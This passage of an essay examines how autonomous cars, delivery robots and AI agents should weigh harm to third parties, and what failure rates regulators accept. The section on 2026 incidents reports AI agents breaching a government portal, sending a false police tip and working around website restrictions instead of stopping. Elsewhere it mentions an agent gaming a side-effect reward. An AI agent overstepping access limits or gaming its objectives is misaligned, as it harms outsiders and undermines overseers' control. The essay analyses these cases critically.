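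Kauppinen favours steering into the ravine. Jerry chose to travel in a way that he knew might endanger others, and he had a reasonable alternative, while Janey only went to the park. Jerry isn't to blame for the accident, but it is fairer for him to bear the harm from his choice than for Janey to. Since his responsibility is slight, she might share some of the risk. The software could choose at random, with perhaps a four-in-five chance of endangering Jerry and a one-in-five chance of endangering Janey.

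The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that someone in Jerry's position did nothing different from other users and was just unlucky. Kauppinen replies that this clears Jerry of blame but doesn't show that a stranger should suffer for his bad luck. Another objection is that people aren't morally required to sacrifice themselves. Kauppinen accepts that a human driver in Jerry's place might be allowed not to steer into the ravine. But a programmer has no special duty to Jerry, and asking Jerry to accept a tiny chance of dying when he gets into the car demands much less of him than asking him to drive off a cliff.

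This argument fits some passengers better than others. A baby in the back seat didn't choose to ride, and a disabled person with no other way to travel may have had no reasonable alternative. The same difficulty arises with people outside the car. Kauppinen compares three students who jump into the road while racing home from a party with three marathon runners sent the wrong way by a misleading sign. Only the students are responsible for the danger they create, but a car's sensors would detect much the same thing in both cases. Kauppinen doubts that software can tell the two groups apart, and counts this as a reason to limit self-driving cars in crowded places, though the lives the cars save might outweigh it.

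In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted a related rule that people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who aren't involved. The rule clearly protects Janey, but how it applies to the cyclist beside the truck is less clear. The cyclist takes part in traffic but adds little danger to it, and a risk of 24 millionths is hardly a sacrifice. Geisslinger cites the same commission to support letting a benefit to one person outweigh a risk to another. A planner could give the cyclist extra protection by weighting the cyclist's risk more heavily. In the two-person example, minimising the weighted total would send the car towards the truck once the cyclist's risk counted for about 1.7 times as much as the passenger's.

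Delivery robots have no passengers, so driving one into a wall to avoid hitting someone costs only money. The robot can't shift the risk of injury to subscribers, who are waiting at home. They can bear more of the burden only by paying more or waiting longer, for instance by accepting a slower design.

### What buyers want

Manufacturers have a commercial reason to favour passengers. Berkey's *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* cites a 2016 survey of US residents by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, in which most respondents preferred to buy a car that put its occupants first. But people also agree, according to Geisslinger, that self-driving cars should minimise overall risk.

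Berkey thinks manufacturers should refuse to sell self-driving cars that always protect their occupants. In one of his cases, a bus with a human driver and 30 passengers swerves into the path of a self-driving car on a cliff road. If the car stays in its lane, the bus has about a 90% chance of going over the cliff. If the car drives into the rock wall, its only occupant has about a 10% chance of dying. A car that always protected its occupant would stay in its lane, causing about 28 expected deaths on the bus to avoid 0.1 expected deaths in the car.

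Berkey also worries that self-driving cars that favour their occupants would shift danger from richer people to poorer ones, because the cars will probably be expensive at first. He argues that software should spread the risks of the road equally unless there is a compelling reason not to, such as reducing the total harm. He would give pedestrians and cyclists extra protection because they impose little danger on others. If self-driving cars cost no more than ordinary ones, however, he would allow them to favour their occupants to some extent over people who chose to drive a more dangerous car.

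Manufacturers have a better argument than profit for favouring their customers. If self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers, even protective ones might reduce everyone's risk, and people might not buy impartial ones. Suppose every 100,000 impartial cars prevent ten deaths a year and every 100,000 protective cars prevent eight. The protective design would then save more lives if it sold over 25% more cars. Berkey agrees that protective cars would be better than no self-driving cars, but doubts that these are the only options, since manufacturers could explain to buyers that an impartial car is still safer than driving themselves.

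Letting owners choose their own settings could leave all of them worse off. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes this as Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller's argument for a compulsory setting. Suppose a selfish setting lowers the owner's yearly risk by one in a million but adds two in a million to other people's risks. Each owner gains by choosing it, but if they all choose it and the added risk falls only on other owners, each owner's yearly risk rises by one in a million. A rule banning the setting would make them all safer.

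But this argument protects non-users only if enough of the added risk happens to fall on owners. If 60% of it fell on people who don't own such a car, each owner would avoid a risk of 1 in a million and bear only 0.8 in a million from the other owners. The owners could then all agree to be selfish. To protect non-users reliably, a rule has to count their interests directly.

Manufacturers are unlikely to provide that protection on their own. Berkey thinks each has a duty not to be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their occupants, but that once one company does so, it is probably permissible for the others to follow. On that view, one company could release all the others from their duty, which is a good reason for a law that binds them all. In a book that Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argue that the public has to decide whom self-driving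 cars should save.

### One driver or a whole fleet

People who agree about whose safety counts can still disagree about how cautious a car should be. Thoma imagines a self-driving car approaching someone stumbling at the side of the road. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills both people in a car coming up behind. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way.

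Suppose a self-driving car would cause 0.003 expected deaths by staying in its lane and 0.002 by changing lanes. A planner that minimises expected deaths would change lanes. Thoma thinks many human drivers would stay where they were, even after careful thought, to rule out killing two people, and she finds this neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer's decision might apply to 100,000 such situations. Always staying in the lane would then cause about 300 deaths, while always changing lanes would cause about 200, with less than a 1% chance of more than 250. A designer who copied the cautious driver would almost certainly cause more deaths.

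Thoma calls this the *moral proxy problem*. A machine that can't be morally responsible acts on some human's behalf, and it may be unclear whose. It could stand in for the user, or for the designers and regulators who control many machines at once. Standing in for the user makes sense because people can reasonably disagree about risk, and because the user has to live with the memory of a crash. Standing in for designers or regulators leads to better results overall, but gives companies or governments control over decisions individuals used to make. Thoma argues that a machine can't do both, because the two perspectives sometimes require different choices.

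The case for the designer's perspective is stronger when the danger falls on non-users. Thoma points out that a compulsory setting is paternalistic only if the choice belonged to the user, and users are not obviously entitled to decide how much to endanger a stranger on the roadside. The person at the roadside also faces three times the risk that either person in the other car does, so changing lanes does not sacrifice one person to a larger total, and an ex ante contractualist would change lanes too.

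However, the designer's advantage depends on accurate estimates. If the chance of a fatal crash in the other lane were really 0.2%, changing lanes 100,000 times would cause about 400 deaths, and staying put would have been better. A human driver might make that mistake once in a lifetime, but every car in a fleet would repeat it until somebody noticed.

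## What assistants and agents owe to third parties

A self-driving car's software can assign a number to a cyclist's risk because its designers know roughly what can go wrong on a road. But people ask language-model assistants to translate contracts, negotiate rents and clean up shared databases, and nobody can list in advance everyone this might affect. Developers therefore mostly describe in prose how an assistant should treat people, and train it to behave that way.

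### The published rules

In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues separate the people whose instructions Claude should follow from those whose interests it should take into account. Claude takes instructions from three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. It treats instructions from anyone else as information. If Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but shouldn't represent that side's interests.

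Askell and colleagues want Claude to do whatever is most beneficial when a principal's wishes conflict with the well-being of outsiders. They compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. Safety codes are fixed rules, though, whereas Claude mostly has to weigh harms against benefits. Relevant factors include how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it affects and whether they consented. Claude's constitution doesn't give a numerical weight for non-users' interests, so Claude has to judge each case.

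Askell and colleagues hold Claude to a higher standard when it acts on its own initiative than when it is asked to act, and they treat harm it causes directly as worse than harm it helps someone else cause. In their example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. An agent that breaks into a website to finish an innocent errand, without being asked to break in, does badly by both standards because it acts on its own initiative and causes the harm directly.

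The constitution ranks ethical conduct above helpfulness, so avoiding harm to a stranger generally matters more than pleasing a user. But this ranking applies to reasons and sets no fixed order among people, so a stranger's slight inconvenience doesn't automatically outweigh a user's important project.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on fixed rules. It ranks instructions by authority, starting with OpenAI's *root* rules, which no developer or user can override. Next are OpenAI's system-level rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions and, last, guidelines that the context can override. Text from webpages and other people's emails has no authority by default, so third parties can't give the assistant orders, but some root rules protect them. For example, if a business asks for the home addresses and credit card details of another firm's employees, the assistant should refuse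 and suggest a more appropriate way to make contact.

OpenAI added a rule about side effects in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Under this rule, agents should do only what the task requires, and should prefer methods that are easy to reverse and that disrupt users and non-users as little as possible. Unless told otherwise, they should also act as if their actions will have real effects, even if the agents are probably being tested. The notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no change to this rule.

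Much of the rule is still about the user. OpenAI wants agents to avoid "bad surprises", meaning lasting bad outcomes the user might not have intended, so damage to a stranger's database might not count if the user doesn't care about it. The assistant and the user also decide between themselves which side effects are acceptable, although they can't override the root rules.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. Anthropic adds that its constitution is for its mainline models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A stranger who receives an agent's email can't easily tell which kind of model sent it.

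### Users and outsiders compared

The two documents give users several things that outsiders don't get:

| | User | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The assistant follows them, within limits | The assistant treats them as information |
| Goals | The assistant works towards them | The assistant tries not to cause harm |
| Honesty | Claude doesn't lie, and volunteers useful information | Claude doesn't lie to people it interacts with |
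| Side effects | The user agrees on what is acceptable | The agent has no general duty to ask |

Some of the difference in how assistants treat users and third parties is reasonable. Nobody can represent both sides in a negotiation, and an assistant that had to advance the goals of everyone it affected could hardly help anyone. This justifies giving users more help than third parties, but not more protection from harm. Customers pay for an assistant's effort, but people don't have to be customers to have a claim not to be harmed by it.

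### Society as a party to alignment

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Iason Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind count society as a party to alignment and regard a system as misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense. On this view, an assistant that helps its user dominate other people is misaligned even if it does exactly what the user wants. An assistant is also misaligned if it unduly restricts its users' freedom for the sake of some collective goal.

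One argument for counting society's interests is that users can accept risks to themselves but not on behalf of strangers. Another is that one model answers millions of people, so each of its decisions works like a policy. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message. If one of them would use the answer to steal $5,000 from a stranger, the expected loss is $5 per answer. On a cost–benefit view, Claude should help only if the answer is worth more than $5 to the average sender. The answer adds less to the expected loss if the thief could easily find the information elsewhere. Askell and colleagues think some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

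But "society" can't give instructions, and its members disagree. A developer that claims to act for society may just be acting on its own opinions. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling respond that developers should align AI with principles that come from fair processes. They argue that helpfulness and obedience to the user's intentions are not enough, because developers also need to justify their systems to the people those systems affect. Their view resembles contractualism but gives more weight to the procedure for choosing principles.

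A developer can count society as a party without letting its assistant pursue the public good on its own initiative. OpenAI forbids its models to enforce law or morality, for instance by reporting a user to the authorities. They should never try to benefit humanity directly unless someone instructs them to. OpenAI itself may contact the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm after a person has reviewed the case. This reduces the risk of an assistant acting on a false suspicion, but it makes potential victims depend on OpenAI's monitoring.

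### Loyalty to the user

In an August 2026 account, Lange bases alignment on what developers owe their users. A *fiduciary*, such as a trustee, exercises judgment over someone else's important interests and must use it for that person's benefit. Lange argues that developers become fiduciaries when users come to rely on an assistant over weeks or months, and that they then owe those users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Under the duty of loyalty, developers may not put their own interests or a third party's ahead of users' interests. Taken alone, this duty might seem to stop a developer from making an assistant less useful in order to protect strangers.

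Outsiders are also vulnerable to developers' decisions, and often have less chance to avoid the consequences. But in Lange's view, control over someone's interests isn't enough to create a fiduciary duty. Employers, for example, have such control without being fiduciaries. The developer must also have undertaken to act in the person's interest, and the person must reasonably rely on that. A developer makes such an undertaking to users by designing an assistant to seem attentive to them, but makes none to the owner of a website the assistant visits. What developers owe that owner must therefore have another basis, such as people's rights not to be harmed.

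Lange lets developers change an assistant to obey the law, prevent abuse or protect third parties. Protecting outsiders must be the real reason for the change, not a cover for commercial aims, and developers must tell users about it. Lange's justification is that no user can reasonably expect a developer to keep an assistant in a form that is illegal to operate. This justification doesn't cover lawful harms. Suppose an agent sends hundreds of legal but pointless enquiries to small businesses to find its user a slightly better price. A developer that limited the enquiries would make the agent less useful to its user, and couldn't claim that the law required the limit.

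A better justification is that loyalty applies only to what a fiduciary is entitled to do. A trustee who refuses to steal a neighbour's land isn't disloyal to the beneficiary, because the beneficiary never had a claim to the land. When several people have a fair claim to the same thing, an AI agent's loyalty means working for its user. The agent may try to get its user the last concert ticket, even though someone else will miss out, but it may not cancel a stranger's booking to free up a seat.

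Developers can also misuse the argument from outsiders' interests. A developer might give in to pressure from a publisher or a government to make its assistant favour them, and call this protecting third parties. On Gabriel and colleagues' view, this would be wrong too, because the assistant would be favouring one outside group at its user's expense. Lange leaves the question of how third parties might capture a developer's authority to later work.

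### Penalties for side effects

Before developers wrote these rules in prose, researchers tried to write similar ones into a system's mathematical objective. Listing every possible harm is impractical, so they looked for a general measure of how much an agent disturbs the world. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues penalised an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. Breaking a vase incurs a penalty because the agent cannot restore it afterwards.

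The results depend on what the agent's actions are compared with. If they are compared with how things were at the start, the agent may interfere with other people to prevent change. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, the agent stopped a person from eating a dish of sushi. If they are compared with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have been smashed without it. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

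In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli instead penalised changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Neither approach requires the agent to know what anybody else wants. But an agent can leave its own options intact and still ruin someone else's, for example by publishing that person's secret.

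Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues addressed other people's interests directly in *Be Considerate* (2022). They rewarded the agent partly according to how well others could pursue their own goals after it had finished. A simple objective of this kind is

score = user's gain + α × (others' prospects afterwards)

The weight α (alpha) plays the role that λ played earlier. Others' prospects are the value of each goal they might have, multiplied by the probability that they have it and can still achieve it.

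Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a server that a colleague also uses. There is a 20% chance that the colleague will need an old folder, which would then be worth 40 points to them, so their prospects start at 8. The agent could delete the folder, compress the user's own files, or compress those files and also reorganise the colleague's folder without asking. With α set at 1, the scores are:

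| | User's gain | Colleague's prospects | Score | Score with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the colleague's folder | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Compress the user's files | 7 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| Compress them and reorganise the folder | 5 | 12 | 17 | 13 |

An agent that counted only the user's gain would delete the folder. The considerate agent keeps the folder but takes time from the user's task to reorganise it, though nobody asked it to. The last column caps the colleague's prospects at their original 8 points, so the agent gains nothing by improving them. It compresses the user's files instead and leaves the folder alone.

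This result depends on both the weight α and the agent's estimate of the chance that the colleague needs the folder. If α were below 0.375, the agent would delete the folder even with the cap. It would also do so with α at 1 if it put that chance below 7.5%. An agent that knows little about outsiders can therefore harm them even if its objective gives them full weight. Asking the colleague would take a minute and probably be more reliable than a better estimate.

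Researchers mostly tested these methods in small simulated worlds. Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used larger worlds, based on a grid simulation called the Game of Life, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). A penalty based on just one randomly generated goal let the agent complete its task while avoiding many side effects. But an agent on the internet can affect far more people in far more ways than one on a grid, and often can't tell what would have happened without it.

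Developers now express the same aims in prose. OpenAI's preference for reversible actions resembles the penalty for making situations harder to reach, and its ban on pursuing unrequested goals serves a similar purpose to the cap. A language model can also use common sense about what a colleague would mind, which the earlier agents lacked. However, developers no longer have a defined quantity that they can measure and test.

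### People who give no ratings

Developers train assistants partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate or compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the assistant towards responses with high predicted scores. When the feedback comes from the assistant's users, other people it affects, such as a stranger whose inbox it fills with emails, don't get to rate its responses.

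Training an assistant on ratings from considerate people only partly protects outsiders. Suppose one response benefits the user by 10 points but harms a stranger by 30, while another benefits the user by 7 and harms nobody. A rater who gave the stranger's loss half the weight of the user's gain would prefer the harmless response. But if only one rater in ten notices the harm, the other nine will choose the harmful response, and the assistant will learn to do the same. Harms to outsiders are especially easy to miss because they often happen later and somewhere else.

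Ratings can fail users too. Lange describes how assistants become sycophantic because raters reward responses that agree with them. Lange sees no conflict of interest in training on feedback that tracks users' real benefit, since loyalty to users requires it. But such feedback could fix the sycophancy and still leave out the interests of third parties.

Developers can also bring outsiders' interests into training by telling paid raters to look for harm to third parties, or by training on written principles, as Anthropic does with its constitution. OpenAI has also revised the Model Spec in response to public input. Such input can improve general rules, but developers won't learn from it that an agent damaged a particular person's records yesterday. To learn about and correct such harm, they need to let people without an account report it, and use those reports in training.

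### Two incidents in 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Both judgments can be right, because the people responsible for health records need to know about a breach before they can check what it affected. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

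Anthropic described similar failures that October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. A false tip could waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, but this one was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

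Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In a separate incident in September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and its frontier training now runs without live internet access, as the company explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures protect outsiders during development, but agents that customers use to send email or make purchases still need access to the outside world.

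The delays show how much outsiders depend on developers to notice and report harm. The Australian government and the Philadelphia police weren't using these agents and had no reason to watch for them. Both companies judged their agents' behaviour partly by the damage it did. That is a poor guide to how serious the failure was, because an agent that works around restrictions may do little damage on one website and a lot on another.

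### When a task burdens someone else

An agent should first check whether its user has the authority to approve the action. A user can let an agent delete the user's own files, but not a colleague's. If a website denies the agent access, the agent should stop and tell the user, even if it could find a way in and the user would welcome it. A restriction may be the only way the website's owner can refuse an agent in advance, and the user can't overrule that refusal. A life-threatening emergency might justify going further, but an agent rarely knows enough to be sure there is one, and it can usually alert a person who does.

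Most tasks burden outsiders in ways that need no special permission. A shop that publishes an email address expects questions, and asking permission first would only add another email. People routinely accept such small burdens from each other. This argument is weaker when agents impose a much larger burden than people would.

Suppose a user asks an agent to reserve tables at six restaurants for Saturday night and cancel five of them that afternoon. The user gets to decide late, and the other five restaurants may each lose a table's earnings. If 10,000 users in a city did this, restaurants would face 50,000 late cancellations in a day. The agent should therefore choose its answer as a policy for everyone who might make this request, and offer to book one table or to cancel the extra ones several days ahead. If the user insists on the original plan, the agent should openly decline that part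 of the task. Secretly booking only one table would deceive the user, and warning restaurants about the user would make the agent the kind of enforcer that OpenAI forbids.

When an agent isn't sure whether an action will harm someone, it should ask. The user may know whether a colleague still needs a folder, but only the colleague can give permission to delete it. If the agent can't reach the colleague, it should do something reversible, such as archiving the folder, or leave the folder alone.

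An agent that has caused damage should stop, keep a record of what it did and tell the user. It shouldn't make further changes to hide the damage or attempt a repair that might make it worse. If the user doesn't tell the person affected, the developer has to, because that person can't correct a record or ask for compensation until they know what happened.

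## Setting an acceptable failure rate

Even an agent with good rules about other people's files will sometimes delete the wrong one, and nobody can build a delivery robot that never hits anyone. Someone therefore has to decide what rate of failure is acceptable. Regulators had to answer the same question about nuclear power stations and chemical plants long before AI.

### Limits on one person's risk

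Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever its benefits, except in unusual cases such as emergency crews saving lives. People tolerate a risk in the middle region for its benefits, provided that those responsible assess it properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable and review it from time to time. A risk in the bottom region is "broadly acceptable", and regulators don't usually ask for further precautions unless a reasonably practicable one is available.

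For deaths, HSE suggests these boundaries:

| Boundary | One person's yearly risk of death |
|---|---|
| Upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Upper limit for members of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable, for both groups | 1 in 1 million |

Averaged over a lifetime, a person has about a 1 in 100 chance of dying in any given year, so an extra one in a million is tiny by comparison. HSE adds that many activities with risks this small make life safer overall. Electricity kills roughly one person in a million each year, but it also lights homes and runs life-support machines. This argument is weaker for the delivery robots because nine in ten residents of the invented city don't use them, whereas almost everyone whom electricity endangers also uses it.

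The upper limits rarely constrain industries, because HSE derived them from the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries are far safer. In 1999–2000, the yearly death rate in British construction was about 1 in 21,000. A robot company that treated 1 in 10,000 as a target could kill 1,000 residents of the city a year and stay within the limit.

HSE is stricter about new developments. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if residents would face a yearly risk of death above 10 in a million, and looks closely at anything between 1 and 10 in a million. It is stricter here because refusing permission for new homes costs relatively little, while making existing sites safer can be expensive. The same reasoning supports stricter limits on an AI product before its launch than after a million people have come to depend on it.

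A risk can also be low on average but serious for a few people. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, which is below the broadly acceptable level. But some landlords skipped cheap safety checks, which put their tenants, many of them young, at higher risk. HSE responded with firm enforcement despite the low average. It describes its numbers as guidelines. In 2025 it said it did not intend to change the principles behind them, although it was reviewing its guidance for inspectors.

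### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, even when those risks are already within a limit. The Court of Appeal explained in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949) that this means weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

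This rule could reverse the cost–benefit verdict on the robots. The slower design costs subscribers $100 million a year and prevents deaths valued at $65 million, so an ordinary cost–benefit analyst would reject it. Under the British rule, the company would have to adopt it unless it could show that paying about $1.50 for each dollar of benefit was grossly disproportionate. If an inspector set the limit at twice the benefit, the company would have to spend up to $130 million.

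HSE gives no fixed ratio of cost to benefit. It says the cost may exceed the benefit by more when the initial risk is large. It is unclear how this applies to the robots, because the risk they pose is small for each resident but large for the city as a whole.

Inspectors usually avoid such calculations by comparing an employer's precautions with established good practice. If a new technology has no established good practice, the employer has to compare the risk with the cost of reducing it. One cautious company can't set the standard for everyone else. If a rival already used slower robots, HSE would not treat them as compulsory until it had evaluated them and recognised them as good practice.

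HSE accepts that accidents will sometimes happen even when a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, because the only way to remove a risk completely is to stop the activity.

### Risks people choose and risks others impose

HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr suggested a much larger gap between chosen and imposed risks, concluding that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones (quoted in Otway and Cohen, *Revealed Preferences*, 1975).

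Starr assumed that accident records reveal how much risk a society will accept for a given benefit. He estimated the death rate and the benefit per person for several activities, and plotted the voluntary and involuntary ones separately. The voluntary activities were about 1,000 times as deadly as involuntary ones with similar benefits.

Otway and Cohen reworked Starr's data and found the ratio speculative. The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen left it out and fitted new curves, the voluntary and involuntary curves crossed, so no single ratio described the gap between them.

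The estimates of benefit also depended heavily on the method used. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American by estimating how much the economy would shrink without it. Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave only about $100. They agreed that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk seem to affect whether people accept it, and noted that Starr himself had urged caution about his results.

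Accident records for involuntary risks show what governments and companies allowed, not what the people exposed accepted. Records of voluntary risks can mislead too. According to an Open University course, if rail season-ticket holders in the UK died at the same rate as smokers, about 1 in 120 a year, the railways would kill over 24,000 of them annually. No government would permit that, but many smokers don't accept their own risk either and are trying to quit.

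Lack of consent is still a good moral reason to set stricter limits on imposed risks. Since the robots can't tell subscribers from non-users on the street, the company should apply the non-users' limit to everyone.

### Comparing machines with human drivers

Regulators can compare self-driving cars with the human drivers they replace. When Britain's Law Commissions asked how safe these cars should be, respondents all agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. The least demanding option was a car that is safer overall than the average driver, an average that includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

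Suppose careful drivers do 90% of the driving and cause 2 deaths per billion miles, while impaired or distracted drivers do the other 10% and cause 32. The average is 5 deaths per billion miles:

(0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 32) = 5

A self-driving car that causes 4 deaths per billion miles is safer than the average driver, who causes 5. If such cars replaced all drivers equally, deaths would fall by 20%. But if they mostly replaced careful drivers, who cause 2, they would double the death rate on those drivers' journeys. Cars that cause 2 deaths per billion miles wouldn't raise the death rate in either case, although total deaths could still rise if cheap self-driving cars led people to travel much more.

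The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the stricter comparison. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" is already the legal standard for judging human driving.

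The principles are not yet final. In June 2026 the minister Simon Lightwood announced a consultation on them that would run until September (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). Depending on the outcome, the government plans to put the principles before Parliament in 2027.

The Department for Transport's consultation document *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten principles and no numerical target. The department considered requiring cars to have a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or to match the safest few per cent of them. It decided that early trials would be too small to show whether a car had met such a target, and that collision records arrive too late to help officials decide whether to authorise it. Officials would instead judge the car's behaviour, such as whether it anticipates hazards and interacts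 safely with cyclists.

Judging a car by how it drives lets officials assess it before it has killed anyone. But a car could drive well in a test and still have a rare fault that no human driver has. The department expects self-driving cars to differ from people in ways that may introduce new risks, yet it also assumes that cars that behave like careful drivers will be equally safe.

Some people want a higher standard. In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents thought it was too low, and others doubted that cars could meet it. The London Assembly Transport Committee, in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), reported public demand for more reassurance about the safety of driverless vehicles than of other vehicles. It was also unconvinced that safety results from American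 cities, including those of the robotaxi company Waymo, would carry over to London's more complex roads.

A higher standard could be a multiple of human safety, such as three times as safe as the average driver. How safe a car must be to meet that standard depends on the drivers, roads and year used for comparison. The British government wants to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 65% by 2035. If it succeeds and people drive as much as they do now, a car three times as safe as today's average driver will be barely safer than the average in 2035.

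### The cost of waiting

The Department for Transport argues that a stricter standard would delay self-driving cars and the improvement in road safety expected from them. The same argument applies to the version of the robot city in which vans kill 20 people a year and robots would kill 10. If the city waited five years for robots that kill only one person a year, the vans would kill 100 people in that time, 50 more than today's robots would.

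Waiting could still save lives in the long run if launching now meant keeping today's robots permanently. The better robots would save nine more lives a year than today's, which would make up for the 50 extra deaths in under six years. But if the company would improve its robots just as fast after launching, waiting would only add deaths. The argument against waiting therefore depends on how launching affects later progress. A company with a profitable service may have less reason to improve it, but it also learns more from real streets than from a test track.

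A technology that reduces total deaths may still kill more people in some groups. Suppose human drivers in a country kill 600 car occupants and 400 pedestrians a year, and self-driving cars would kill 300 occupants and 450 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by a quarter, but pedestrians would be in more danger.

The department says that better road safety overall shouldn't come at the expense of any group of road users. Its draft principle is weaker, because cars would only have to avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group. A manufacturer might argue that 50 more pedestrian deaths are proportionate to 300 fewer deaths among occupants.

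Refusing the cars would protect the 50 extra pedestrians but leave 300 more occupants to die. A better response is to require changes that protect pedestrians, such as lower speeds where people walk, and to approve the cars once no group is worse off. If no such change is possible, the regulator has to choose between the groups, and the lower total number of deaths doesn't settle that choice by itself.

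### What the law leaves open

An AI system that does something people never did, or did only on a small scale, can't be compared with a careful and competent human. General AI rules therefore rely on the idea of *residual risk*, the risk that remains after a developer has taken safety measures. According to *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), Article 9(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, is judged acceptable. But the Act doesn't fully specify how to make that judgment.

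The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also sets no limit in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. As van Lier and colleagues describe it, organisations using the framework should document and monitor residual risks, including those to affected communities, and compare them with an explicit risk tolerance. NIST leaves the choice of tolerance to organisations, communities and regulators.

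NIST recommends that developers stop development and deployment when risks are unacceptable, for example when a system is already causing severe harm. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) quote this recommendation in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* and advise developers of the largest models to set their own thresholds.

Leaving the limit open makes sense for a law that covers many kinds of product, since a single number probably wouldn't work for both a hiring tool and a surgical robot. But it also lets companies choose limits that suit them. One robot company could accept ten deaths a year while another decides that even one is too many, and both could fully document their decisions.

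### Acceptable misalignment

Van Lier and colleagues ask what would make the remaining risk acceptable. They first argue that nobody can fully align a robot with human values. Whoever chooses the values may not represent everyone, and the chosen values may be too vague or may conflict. Values also change over time, and engineers may be unable to build them into a machine in all their complexity. Some failures will therefore always occur, and even a closely aligned robot might learn to do something intolerable.

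They compare the problem to building a playground. Children will fall whatever the designer does, so the designer limits how far they can fall and puts something soft underneath. On this view, misalignment is acceptable only if the remaining risk meets three conditions:

- It is *limited*, meaning that there are credible bounds on the harm. Besides probability and severity, this depends on how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible, and whether many small risks could add up to a serious one.
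- It is *justified*, which depends on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it and who can get protection or redress. Public acceptance isn't enough, because people may accept a technology when they lack information or have no realistic alternative.
- Its assessment is *modifiable*, so that people can revise it when circumstances change. A metal slide that was once safe may burn children in hotter summers.

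The delivery robots do badly on the second condition, since non-users suffer nine-tenths of the deaths and get nothing in return. They could meet the third if the city issued one-year licences. It is harder to say whether they meet the first, because the expected number of deaths is known but the deaths are irreversible.

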